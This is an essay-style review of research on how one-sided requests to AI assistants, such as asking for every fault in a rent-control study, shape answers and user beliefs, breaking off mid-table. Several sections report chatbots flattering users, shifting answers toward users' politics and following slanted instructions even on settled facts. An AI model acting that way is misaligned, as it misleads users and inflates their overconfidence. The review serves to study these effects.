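Brenner and colleagues tried to make the gap in the evidence obvious. They repeatedly told the students that the jurors had read both sides, and explained that what each person read was chosen at random. The arguments added no facts to the background summary, and a reader could easily have guessed most of them.

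The first experiment involved 137 students at San Jose State University. Those who read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted 12.3 votes for the plaintiff on average, and those who read only the defendant's predicted 9.5. The jurors predicted 11.3. In all six cases, the one-sided readers leaned towards the side they had read, though the gap between the two groups varied from half a vote to nearly six. It tended to be largest when the two sides' arguments were about equally persuasive.

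Each student also gave a range that they were 90 percent sure contained the true number of votes. The one-sided readers' ranges averaged 10.4 votes, compared with 11.1 for the jurors, even though these readers had less information and should have given wider ranges. This extra confidence was small but statistically reliable. Readers who saw only the plaintiff's side made larger errors than the jurors, while those who saw only the defendant's side were as accurate as the jurors.

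The jurors had voted before they predicted, which might have affected their confidence. In the second experiment, Brenner and colleagues therefore gave both sides' arguments to 54 Stanford students and had only half of them vote first. Voting did not significantly change the predictions, and the two groups' ranges had the same average width.

For the third experiment, actors played the lawyers in two of the cases and argued on video for nearly four minutes each. Among the 203 students who watched, those who heard only one side leaned further toward it than the readers had. They predicted 12.6 votes for the plaintiff after hearing only the plaintiff's lawyer and 7.7 after hearing only the defendant's, while students who heard both predicted 9.9. The one-sided viewers again gave slightly narrower ranges, but this time their predictions weren't significantly less accurate.

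In the fourth experiment, 149 Stanford students read one side of each of the same two cases. Before making their predictions, half of them rated the arguments they hadn't seen against the ones they had just read, on a five-point scale from "much weaker" to "much stronger". The gap between the predictions of the plaintiff's and defendant's readers was 7.1 votes among students who didn't do this and 2.7 among those who did.

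On average, the students expected the missing side to be only slightly weaker than the one they had read, but they seem not to have thought about it until someone asked. Most also had the right idea about confidence, since 60 percent of those asked said they would be more sure of their prediction if they had seen both sides. In the earlier experiments, though, people who had seen both sides were less sure.

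Some gap between the groups might have been reasonable, because a student who finds one side's arguments stronger than the background suggested has learned something in that side's favour. But the rating question removed more than half of the gap without giving students any new information. This would be hard to explain if their original predictions had properly allowed for the missing side.

The participants were students judging legal cases in which they had no personal stake, and the evidence for the rating remedy comes from one experiment with two cases. The rent-control supporter does have a stake, so when asked how the California study would stand up to the same scrutiny, they might sincerely tick "much better", and the question would then do little good. Direct replications of the four experiments are hard to find, but later studies have tested similar situations with more people or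 tighter controls.

### Why people overlook what is missing

*The illusion of information adequacy* (Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher, 2024) reports a larger experiment with 1,261 people online. The participants read about a school whose water supply was drying up and recommended whether it should merge with another school. Some read three arguments for merging and three against. Others read only the three for or only the three against. Everyone also read one neutral fact.

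Of those who read both sides, 55 percent recommended a merger, compared with about 88 percent of those who read only arguments for it and about 23 percent of those who read only arguments against it. People who read one side rated the adequacy of their information as highly as people who read both, and they were more confident that their recommendation was the best one (71 versus 65 on a 100-point scale).

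Half of the one-sided readers then read the missing arguments. About two thirds kept their original recommendation, but enough people switched that the groups' overall recommendations no longer differed detectably from those of people who had read both sides from the start. Their average confidence also fell. Gehlbach and colleagues had expected first impressions to last longer, and they suspect that people changed their minds because nobody had strong views about an invented school. If they are right, the rent-control supporter might be harder to persuade.

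These participants had no warning that their article was one-sided, whereas Brenner's students knew. The supporter is somewhere in between, because they know they asked for faults in one study but may not be thinking about that when they read the answer.

People can suspect that whoever selected the evidence is biased and still find the selection persuasive. In *Stronger evidence isn't always better*, Perfors, Navarro and Shafto (2018) showed 571 people two or three interviews selected by a journalist, either with climate scientists or with voters discussing a candidate. Readers were much more likely to call the journalist biased if all the interviewees agreed than if one dissented, yet their average confidence in the conclusion was also higher, at 82.8 percent compared with 69.0 percent. They could have been right to be more confident, since a dissenter is evidence against the conclusion,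 so the result doesn't show whether they made enough allowance for the bias they suspected.

It's hard to say exactly how far a jury prediction should move after one side's arguments. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, avoided this problem by using numbers. In an experiment at the University of Bonn, a computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating the average of the six. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as their guess. It added numbers from the other side only if there were fewer than three to show. Participants were told this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

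In one round, a participant who guessed "above 100" would have seen 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. The two hidden numbers must have been below 100, so the best guess for each is 70, which brings the estimate for all six down to 110. The median answer was 120 among participants who had to work out the hidden numbers themselves, compared with 110 in a control group that saw the same four numbers plus two 70s.

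Enke scored answers from 0 (fully allowing for the hidden numbers) to 1 (simply averaging the visible ones). Across all eight rounds, participants with hidden numbers scored about half a point higher than the control group. Many of them fully allowed for the hidden numbers and many others ignored them completely, so the gap didn't come from everyone making the same moderate error. Only about half of the participants followed a stable method, but 87 percent of those who did fell into one of these two groups. Telling people the correct answers to six practice rounds didn't reduce the error.

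Enke concludes that for many people the hidden numbers don't come to mind. Inability to do the arithmetic explains little of why people ignore them. When Enke asked participants for the expected average of numbers known to be above or below 100, almost 80 percent answered correctly. In another version, the computer hid numbers at random, so nobody had to correct for a slanted selection, yet people ignored the hidden numbers about as often.

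Participants ignored the hidden numbers more when the visible ones were harder to average. Enke compared groups for whom every hidden number was 70, but some saw awkward numbers such as 104 and 148 while others saw only 130s. A long, technical list of faults might similarly leave a user with less attention for what the list omits, although these experiments did not involve criticism of a study.

Enke also gave one group a hint, in their instructions and on their screens, to pay attention to the numbers that the computer had not shown. Their median score was 0.10 and their average was 0.30, while both were 0.50 in a group without the hint. The group without the hint was a repeat of the main experiment, with much the same result. In an earlier set of similar experiments, in which the computer drew 15 numbers instead of six, people also neglected the numbers they had not been shown, and a hint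 also helped.

Economists call this error selection neglect. In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) found strong selection neglect in an investment game where players could learn from other people's outcomes, and it made the players too optimistic.

Enke's hint and Brenner's rating question both worked by reminding people of the missing evidence, and an asymmetry flag might do the same for the supporter. But Enke's participants could calculate what a hidden number was likely to be, and Brenner's students could guess most of the other side's arguments from the background summary. The supporter can't tell in advance whether the California study has a fatal fault. They can only expect that an assistant would list faults in that study too if asked.

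## How a slanted request shapes the answer and the user's beliefs

Someone who suspects that coffee is bad for them may search for "caffeine health risks", read a page of results about risks, and still have the same suspicion afterward. Experiments support each of these steps, though people's beliefs only weakly affect how they word their searches. The rent-control supporter's request is more slanted than that search, and researchers know much less about how such requests affect people's beliefs.

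### From beliefs to wording

*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants in total. In the first, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics, including caffeine and crime rates, and wrote a Google search term they would use to learn more. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis rated which way each term leaned.

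Most of the terms were neutral, but those that leaned one way tended to match the writer's beliefs. The correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.24, so beliefs accounted for only about 2 to 6 percent of the variation in wording. The correlation was higher, at 0.34, in a second study, where 713 people named a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8 percent of these people said they had worded the search to confirm what they already believed, and leaving them out barely changed the result. Most of the slant therefore seems unintended, whereas the rent-control supporter knows they are asking for faults.

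### From narrow answers to beliefs

Leung and Urminsky assigned the wording at random to isolate its effect. In six studies with 1,658 participants, each person searched Google for one of two opposite phrases, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad", and then gave their opinion. In another study, 774 people read ChatGPT-3.5's reply to such a phrase. The last two columns of the table show the gap between the two groups' opinions in standard deviations. Researchers usually call a gap of 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

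| Topic | Search terms that leaned one way | Correlation of belief and wording | Gap after Google | Gap after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health effects of caffeine | 25% | 0.13 | 1.08 | 0.1 |
| Future gas prices | 16% | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Future crime rates | 9% | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Nuclear energy | 17% | 0.19 | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| Coronavirus and the economy | 34% | 0.24 | 0.50 | not tested |
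| Bitcoin and society | 13% | 0.21 | 0.69 | not tested |

The 0.1 for caffeine is probably a misprint. The paper calls that gap highly significant, but a gap of 0.1 could not be highly significant with roughly 190 readers.

ChatGPT's replies mentioned the other side. Its answer about the benefits of caffeine, for example, warned that too much can cause insomnia and a fast heartbeat. Readers' opinions still ended up about half a standard deviation apart on the other three topics. The caveats may have reduced the gap somewhat, but the study had no version without them for comparison.

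The gap came from the content of the results, not the search phrase. When Leung and Urminsky showed 251 people the same balanced page of results under different search phrases, beliefs about caffeine did not differ between the groups. Narrow results also influenced people who had picked the subject themselves. In a study of 674 people, those who saw results about the benefits of their chosen food rated it 4.30 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.62 for those who saw results about its risks. The paper reports this effect as 1.97 standard deviations, but its test statistic corresponds to about 0.35.

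The answers can affect what people do as well as what they say. In a laboratory study, 346 Dutch undergraduates searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine and then chose an energy drink to take home. Fifty-two percent of those who had read about benefits chose a caffeinated drink, compared with 36 percent of those who had read about risks.

These gaps come from giving people opposite answers, so they overstate the effect of ordinary searching, in which most people choose neutral words. In one study, 751 people wrote their own search terms about caffeine. Half then used their own term, and the other half all searched for "caffeine health benefits and risks". Among those who used their own term, each extra point of initial belief was associated with an extra 0.64 points of final belief, compared with 0.55 in the other group. The direction of people's search terms explained only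 about 0.045 of that 0.64, so people mostly kept their beliefs for other reasons.

AI-powered Bing, which used GPT-4, also produced the effect for caffeine in a study of 296 people. Bing sometimes rewrote a slanted query before answering it, for instance turning "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons".

Sharma, Liao and Xiao reported in 2024 on an experiment with 272 participants, in which people who looked up a policy issue with a chatbot asked more questions that fitted their existing views than people who used a conventional search engine. The chatbots of that time are now so outdated that the result is mainly of historical interest.

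### Changing the user's habits or the answer

Leung and Urminsky tried two ways of getting users to correct for a narrow search. The first was to have them search again. In a study of 130 people, those who searched twice held on to their initial beliefs at least as firmly as those who searched once.

The second was to have people imagine the opposite search. In this study, 431 people searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine. Before giving their opinions, half of them considered how their beliefs might have differed if they had used the opposite term. The other half considered this afterward. The gap in opinion between the benefits and risks groups was 1.67 points when the question came at the end and 0.87 points when it came first. Asking the question first therefore removed about half of the gap, somewhat less than the reduction Brenner and colleagues got by having students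 rate the arguments they hadn't seen.

Leung and Urminsky also changed the answers without telling participants. In one study, 793 people asked a chatbot how age affects mental abilities. One version had instructions to give the most relevant and accurate answer, and the other had instructions to cover pros, cons and several perspectives. Both kept to about 250 words. Users of the broader version came away with a more favourable view of ageing (3.98 versus 3.40, or about 0.4 standard deviations) and rated its answers no less useful or relevant. Two studies with a custom search engine had similar results, one with 770 people on ageing and one with 193 on caffeine.

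Leung and Urminsky conclude that changing the answers works better than prompting the user. This is plausible, but none of their studies compared the two approaches directly. The studies of broader answers measured whether beliefs changed, and a more favourable view of ageing isn't necessarily more accurate. People's beliefs on the topics studied are also fairly easy to shift, and Leung and Urminsky expect smaller effects where people hold strong views.

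Users might also accept being offered a choice. In a small survey of 101 people, 84 percent were interested in a "Search Broadly" button that would give them a wider range of results.

### How far assistants follow the slant

Models newer than ChatGPT-3.5 also follow the direction of a request. Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, give the example of MSG, a flavouring that scientists consider safe in small amounts. A model asked which health risks of MSG are scientifically proven is likely to focus on the alleged harms and neglect that consensus. Kim and Torr found that rewording factual questions in this way substantially changed how often models answered correctly. They add that a one-sided answer isn't always a problem, since some users want only one side.

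In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of stating a belief from the effect of giving an instruction. Their 160 prompts covered ten topics, from abortion to the angles of a triangle, and each began with the user's belief. In some prompts, a yes-or-no question came next. In others, the user first told the model to focus on evidence supporting that belief or on evidence challenging it. Six models answered every prompt ten times.

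A model that ignored the instruction would still match it half the time, because any answer that follows "support" goes against "challenge". Actual rates ranged from 59 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 84 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. When the prompt stated a belief but gave no instruction, the answers agreed with the belief 47 to 57 percent of the time, which is close to chance. Longer reasoning made no clear difference.

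The instruction influenced answers even about settled facts. When the question was whether a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, answers matched the instruction 75 percent of the time, the rate to expect if the instruction decided half of the answers and had no effect on the rest. Some models justified answering that they don't by citing curved surfaces, on which the angles add up to something else. Such a reply would mislead a schoolchild even if each point in it were true.

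This evidence suggests that the supporter's words "find everything wrong" affect the answer more than the remark "I support rent control". The comparison isn't exact, because Adas and colleagues had models challenge the user's own view, whereas the supporter wants the assistant to attack someone else's. They also required the models to give a verdict, and a model that has just been told to look for opposing evidence may give a matching verdict just to complete the task.

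A user's beliefs may affect a chatbot's answers more over a long conversation. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-4o and Grok talk with users played by another AI model. These simulated users had five political outlooks, from the populist right to the anti-establishment left, and tried to win the chatbots over on immigration, elections and vaccines. In 60 to 90 percent of the conversations, the chatbot moved towards the user's initial view.

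That figure is hard to interpret because the simulated user decided when the chatbot had come to agree, and a fair-minded chatbot could have accepted some of the claims on both sides. For example, a chatbot could consistently agree with both the conservative character who argued that people have a right to question official medical claims and the liberal character who argued that American elections are overwhelmingly secure.

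Factual questions at the end of the conversations are better evidence. When asked whether many illegal immigrants voted in the 2020 presidential election, ChatGPT explicitly said no to more than 85 percent of centrist and liberal characters, but to only about 60 to 70 percent of those on the far right. The rest typically got a softer denial, such as that there was no credible evidence of widespread fraud. When asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, ChatGPT said no almost every time, whoever was asking. Bisbee and colleagues think the chatbots adapt to the user when a question leaves room to hedge. The researchers describe their estimates as upper bounds, because real users rarely express their politics so clearly.

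According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, a Financial Times analysis found that the major chatbots nudge most users towards more moderate views, with Grok leaning to the centre-right and the others to the centre-left. This is compatible with the finding that chatbots soften their answers for partisans.

### What agreeable answers do to certainty

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments, with 3,285 participants, on how chatbots affect political opinions. After a brief conversation with a chatbot that agreed with them, people held more extreme opinions and were more certain of them. A chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbot and considered it unbiased, but saw the challenging one as highly biased.

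The agreeable chatbot flattered people and gave them facts from one side. The one-sided facts made opinions more extreme and more certain, while the flattery mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports a similar pattern for ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates in order of preference. Participants read information either for or against it, in a neutral or flattering tone. The slant of the information strongly affected their attitudes, and the flattery had a smaller effect. Both effects were weaker among people who had already encountered ranked-choice voting.

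If these results hold more widely, much of the effect would remain without the flattery in an assistant's answers. For example, a list of faults in the San Francisco study could leave out any praise for the supporter, but every fact in it would still count against the study.

Personal advice can have a similar effect on certainty. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. They also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants, some of whom discussed real conflicts of their own. Those who got agreeable advice became more convinced that they were right and, as Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports, less likely to apologise. According to The Decoder, a technology news site,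 neither making the chatbot's tone more neutral nor telling people that the advice came from an AI helped. A quarrel with a friend is very different from a dispute about housing economics, though, and the participants usually had only their own side of the story to offer.

Agreeable answers could also mislead someone who reasons carefully. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking a chatbot whether films are getting longer, or whether they are getting shorter. The chatbot is likely to say yes to either question. A user who takes that answer as independent evidence will become more certain without getting closer to the truth.

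The main evidence against this comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 people AI advice on 30 kinds of decision from economics and the social sciences. The model was measurably sycophantic, offering more points in favour of whatever the person already leaned towards. Yet on average the advice moved people away from their initial leanings, which most of the experts surveyed had not predicted.

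One possible explanation is that people already knew the arguments for their own side, so only the few opposing points in the advice were new to them. If so, the result wouldn't apply to the supporter's list of faults, which has no opposing points.

### When the request is only for faults

Asking a model for faults might also lead it to invent some. In tests by Zubeldia and colleagues, GPT-5.5 had a low rate of false objections, and most of the 12 AI reviewing systems stayed below 10 percent. Mathematical objections were the main source of false ones. But a request for a referee report is milder than a demand to list everything wrong.

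The reviewers were worse at finding all the real errors. Zubeldia and colleagues also planted 357 errors in copies of the papers, ranging from subtle slips to blatant contradictions. With a one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found about 60 percent of those in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12 percent. GPT-5.5 caught 80 percent of the numerical errors but only 22 percent of the cases in which a paper misreported a source it cited. So a list of faults that doesn't mention the citations is only weak evidence that they are accurate.

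False alarms are more common in some studies of computer code. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a faulty one. They used three prompts, asking only whether the program met the requirement, asking also for an explanation, or asking for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no. The models often rejected correct programs, and did so more often when asked for explanations and corrections. The models included GPT-4o and two small open ones, so current assistants may do better.

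In one test, newer models rarely invented faults when the prompt didn't suggest that there were any. For *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with one solvable problem and one made physically impossible by a single changed detail. The 14 models could mark a problem as "solved" or "cannot solve". One older open model marked 14 of the solvable problems "cannot solve", each time on the grounds that the calculation was too hard to do by hand. The other 13 models used "cannot solve" 279 times, and in 275 of those cases they named the planted flaw.

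Yang and Wang then changed the options for four models from one company, replacing "cannot solve" with "flawed" and telling the models to name and explain any defect. The models were free to report none. Three of the four rejected significantly more of the impossible problems, but looking harder for faults also led three to solve fewer of the valid ones.

A model's explanation was sometimes more accurate than its verdict. Three recent models together failed 12 times to reject an impossible problem. In 11 of those replies, the model pointed out the flaw, solved a corrected version, and still marked the original as solved. A user who reads only the verdict could therefore miss a serious fault that the assistant has found.

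False objections also take time to sort out. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes how an economic theorist used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to attack proofs. Some of its objections came from a mismatch in notation, and others came from asking for more generality than the argument needed. The theorist treated each objection as a lead to check, and took a proof's survival as evidence, but not a guarantee, that it was right. The supporter could do the same with the San Francisco study, but only if they know enough statistics to check the leads.

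A direct test of whether models invent fewer faults when the user adds "if you find nothing serious, say so" is hard to find. The nearest evidence suggests that permission alone may not be enough, because Jin and Chen's models always had the option to approve a program, and GPT-5.4 had the option to approve proposals in SoundnessBench when it rejected every sound one. Both results came from prompts that encouraged criticism in other ways, so a plain sentence of permission might do more good in an ordinary request.

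### From a requested attack to a belief

None of these experiments measured people's beliefs after they asked an assistant to attack a claim. Leung and Urminsky studied requests for information, and the experiments on agreeable chatbots involved conversations and advice. Adas and colleagues came closest by instructing models to challenge a view, but they measured only the models' answers. We therefore have to infer from other situations how a requested attack affects the supporter's beliefs.

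Asking for an attack could affect the supporter's beliefs more than a slanted search would, because the answer is more one-sided. It could also affect them less, because the supporter knows they asked for faults and can allow for that. But Enke's participants knew exactly how the computer had selected their numbers, and many still made no allowance for it. The supporter may also already believe little of the San Francisco study, in which case the list would mainly make them more certain.

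An experiment could test whether a slanted request changes the user's beliefs by giving people two opposing studies and randomly assigning them to ask an assistant for faults in one, both or neither. It would have to measure their confidence in both studies before and after, since a list of one study's faults might also change their opinion of the other. The assignment would need to be random because people who choose to request an attack on a study probably doubt it already.

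## Writing the attack as asked

An assistant has to answer the rent-control supporter whether or not anyone runs that experiment. The simplest reply is to list only the faults in the San Francisco study. This suits people who will face an opponent, such as debaters and lawyers, and it lets other users decide what to ask about. A more ambitious defence, that truth emerges when each side attacks the other, doesn't work for someone who never hears a reply. The list should be honest and equally good whichever side asks for one.

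### People who need only one side

Suppose a student has to defend rent control in a debate. They need to know the weaknesses of the San Francisco study because the other team will cite it, and they may have to argue the opposite side in the next round. A tenants' lawyer needs to know them too when a landlords' brief relies on the study. A journal referee looks for faults to help the editor judge whether a paper is sound, and economists look for faults in their own papers before a referee can find them. A city might also check a consultant's housing report for faults before acting on it.

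These people don't need the assistant to defend the study. The landlords' lawyer will do that in court, the editor can consult other referees and let the authors reply, and the economist already knows the paper's strengths. They would have little use for a page of counterpoints.

The supporter may type the same words as any of them. To treat the supporter differently, an assistant would have to guess why each user was asking, and it would often guess wrong. Guessing could also add a new bias, with the assistant believing one party's debaters more readily than the other's. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* found that models already shift their answers to suit the politics of whoever seems to be asking.

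Most people who discuss politics with Claude seem to want material for their own thinking. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75 percent of US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, including academic and professional research on policy. Only about 0.01 percent included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for.

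Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the share of political conversations rose to about 10 percent on Election Day. Most people with election questions wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help with a decision when it concerned a judicial race or a ballot measure. Californians have voted on rent control several times, so the supporter could easily be a voter who wants help weighing the evidence. These figures don't show how many people wanted one side attacked.

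### Leaving the choice to the user

Writing the attack as asked also treats users as capable of deciding what they need. The supporter may have read the San Francisco study twice, or know the case against rent control from years of arguing about it. An assistant that volunteers a defence of the study assumes the supporter doesn't already know it.

Much of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public rulebook for its models, builds on this idea. The company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that OpenAI wants its models to follow instructions even when some people might disagree with the result, because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. OpenAI also tells models to attempt most requests straight away and state their assumptions, instead of questioning the user first. An assistant that asked the supporter "Why do you want to know?" before doing anything would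 be going against that advice.

If a user asks whether rent control works, an OpenAI model should give a balanced answer by default. OpenAI tells the model to present the strongest arguments for each position, and to give each position attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how well the evidence supports it. But if the user asks for only one side's arguments, the model should generally provide them, wherever that side falls on the spectrum of opinion.

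OpenAI illustrates this with sample answers. In one example, a user asks for an argument that cities should limit buildings to three storeys. The approved answer argues that low buildings preserve a human scale and strengthen communities, without mentioning that a limit might make housing scarcer. OpenAI marks another answer as a violation because it refuses and argues against the limit instead. In a second example, a user asks for a critique of OpenAI's decision not to release all its models openly, and the answer criticises the decision without defending the company.

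The printed samples break off after a few sentences, so they don't rule out a caveat at the end. In one sample, a user asks for an argument that Stalin was a good leader, and the approved answer opens with the caveat that his regime was responsible for millions of deaths. Rent control is much more like the building-height example, so an OpenAI model that follows these samples would probably write the supporter's attack without counterpoints.

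OpenAI is much stricter when the model chooses the slant. The model must not pursue its own agenda by steering users, and OpenAI counts selective emphasis and omitting viewpoints as steering. Replying with four faults in the San Francisco study would be steering if the supporter had asked only what the study found, but it is an acceptable answer to "Find everything wrong with this study."

OpenAI's honesty rule complicates this. By default, a model must not deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth, unless the user explicitly waives the rule. A user who asks for faults has plausibly waived the need to hear the general case for the study, but has not clearly waived the need to hear facts that bear on a fault the assistant lists. For example, suppose the assistant warns that the older buildings may have been due for redevelopment anyway,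 but knows that the researchers checked for this and found no sign of it. If it leaves out the check, it misleads the supporter about that fault.

These rules are from the version of 27 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated the document in December 2025, mainly to add principles for teenage users, and again in August 2026, to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The August update could affect the supporter's request, since "find everything wrong" presupposes that something is wrong. The notes list no change to the rule on presenting one side.

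### What US federal buyers allow

The US government also distinguishes between a slant that the user requests and one that the developer builds in. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires the language models that federal agencies buy to follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, includes answering truthfully when a user wants facts or analysis. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write both principles into their contracts.

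If a federal housing analyst asked for an attack on the San Francisco study, the model could therefore write it without breaking the neutrality rule. The order doesn't require the model to add the other side. But the model could not make up faults, because the analyst would be asking for analysis, which has to be truthful.

OpenAI allows developers more than this. In one of its examples, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model complies, though the user may not know about the instruction. A vendor that sold such a product to a federal agency would probably have to disclose the instruction.

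The order covers only what the government buys, but it has made neutrality commercially important. Fortune reported that Anthropic published its November 2025 test of political even-handedness while the administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI".

### When each side argues its own case

Mercier and Sperber's theory in *Why do humans reason?* (2011) could justify one-sided attacks more generally. They propose that people evolved to reason mainly to persuade others and to judge other people's arguments. If so, confirmation bias can be useful in a discussion, because each person finds the best case for their own side while the others look for its weaknesses, and nobody has to research both sides.

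Mercier and Sperber's evidence includes experiments in which groups solve problems that defeat most individuals. In *Collaborative Reasoning*, Moshman and Geil (1998) asked students which of four cards they needed to turn over to test a rule. Nine percent of those who worked alone got it right, compared with 75 percent of groups of five or six. If groups had succeeded only when they included someone who could solve the puzzle alone, about 40 percent would have got it right, so the discussion itself seems to have helped. But once someone explains the answer, everyone else can see that it is correct. That rarely happens in arguments about rent control.

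Opponents are useful partly because people are lenient with arguments for what they already believe. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) had people solve logic problems and explain their answers. The participants later judged answers supposedly from other people who disagreed with them, but one was really their own earlier answer. More than half of those who missed the trick rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to reject it if it was wrong. Because the assistant's list supports their side, the supporter probably won't examine it as critically as an opponent of rent control would.

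Mercier and Sperber's theory is therefore a poor defence of the private chat. They argue that people who reason alone, or only with others who agree, tend to become overconfident or more extreme because nobody challenges them. A list of faults from an assistant gives the supporter more arguments without challenging the supporter's own view.

Courts also have each lawyer argue one side, but the judge or jury hears both. American lawyers have duties of candour too, which most states base on the American Bar Association's *Model Rules of Professional Conduct*. For example, a lawyer must tell the court about a binding precedent that directly hurts their client's case if the other side has missed it. When a judge hears only one side, as can happen with an emergency order, the lawyer must disclose every material fact they know, including the harmful ones, because nobody else is there to do it.

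The supporter reading alone is in a similar position to that judge, except that they can ask about the other study whenever they like. But the students Brenner and colleagues tested, who predicted jury votes after reading one side, seem not to have thought about the missing side until someone asked.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, show when a decision-maker can rely on advocates who never lie but may leave things out. A single advocate can be enough for a sceptic who knows what the advocate could have revealed and assumes the worst about anything missing. A more trusting person needs advocates with opposed interests, so that each reveals what the other would hide. Many of Enke's participants ignored the hidden numbers completely, so many users are probably closer to the trusting person than to the sceptic.

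People can also judge a question better after hearing two AI advocates than after hearing one. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between two answers to a question about a story they hadn't read. Two models that had the text argued for opposite answers, and people then chose correctly 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent with no help. They did less well when a single model argued for one answer, which could be right or wrong, than when two models debated. The models are outdated, and the questions had clear answers in the text, so the figures may not carry over to policy disputes.

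The theory supports writing the attack when the supporter will share it where an opponent can answer. If they post the list on a housing forum, landlords and economists can point out its mistakes, perhaps with help from their own assistants. But if they only send it to friends who also favour rent control, there may be no reply.

### What an honest attack contains

An assistant can write the attack as asked without making it as damaging as possible. It can keep a one-sided critique honest by listing only real faults, ranking them by how much they matter, and separating those that would overturn the conclusion from trivial ones. If the claim holds up, the assistant should be willing to tell the user so.

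The supporter's four objections to the San Francisco study look quite different once the assistant does this:

| Fault | What it could affect | How serious it is |
|---|---|---|
| The older buildings may have been due for redevelopment anyway | The estimate that landlords cut supply by 15 percent | Possibly fatal, if the older buildings were already losing tenants faster before the 1994 vote |
| The citywide rise in rents is inferred from the lost supply | The claim about citywide rents | Serious for that claim, but it leaves the supply estimate intact |
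| The study covers only small buildings in one city | Predictions about other buildings and cities | Limits where the result applies |
| The address records covered about 44 percent of adults in 1990 | Estimates of who moved and how many tenants remained | Probably minor, unless coverage changed differently in the older and newer buildings |

An unranked list would give all four the same weight. The supporter might even lead with "it covers only one city", which is the easiest to understand but doesn't show that Diamond and colleagues were wrong about how San Francisco's landlords behaved.

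The redevelopment objection deserves the most work. Diamond and colleagues had address records from 1990 onwards, so the assistant can compare the older and newer buildings in the years before the vote. If the older buildings were already losing tenants faster, some or all of the 15 percent may have had a cause other than rent control. If the two groups' trends were similar, the objection is much weaker, though something else could still have affected the older buildings after 1994. In that case, the assistant should tell the supporter that it found no fatal flaw and that the study remains good evidence that landlords in San Francisco reduced supply.

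Some of this information favours the study, but the assistant is still only answering the supporter's question by explaining how serious each fault is. A counterpoint would go further, for example by citing the other studies of supply in Kholodilin's review.

The assistant should also say what it checked, because it may not have looked for every kind of fault and can miss some that it does look for, as GPT-5.5 did with misreported citations. For example, it could write, "I compared the main estimates with the tables and found no discrepancy, but I didn't check the sources." The supporter can then better judge how strongly the lack of a reported fault suggests that there isn't one.

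An honest critique is also more useful to people who want to win an argument. A debater who opens with the strongest objection is harder to answer than one who opens with a weaker one, such as the sample's coverage. A judge may not trust the next objection from a lawyer who has already filed ten weak ones. The assistant can write the speech or brief as one-sidedly as the user likes, leave the rankings out of it, and explain separately which points an opponent will find easiest to answer.

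The rankings matter even more for a user with no opponent. A report of a fatal fault is much stronger evidence when the assistant is willing to say it found none.

### The same service for the other side

If an assistant writes this kind of critique for supporters of rent control but lectures opponents about the limits of evidence, it is taking sides. Writing the attack as asked is fair only if the assistant would do the same for the other side, and paired-prompt tests measure whether it does.

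Anthropic has reported results from such tests for each of its models since February 2025, and it published an automated version that November. The test now has 1,350 pairs of prompts, which cover 150 topics and nine types of task. An AI model grades the answers on three measures:

- **Even-handedness** is whether the model answers both prompts in a pair with similar depth and quality.
- **Opposing perspectives** is whether an answer acknowledges other viewpoints.
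- **Refusals** is how often the model declines the request.

The November 2025 figures in the table come from eWeek's *Anthropic*, a trade-press report that omits some of the results. The 2026 figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. They measure the model without the standing instructions it gets in Anthropic's app. Because Anthropic keeps revising the test, small differences between the two years mean little.

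| Model | When reported | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | November 2025 | 97% | not given | not given |
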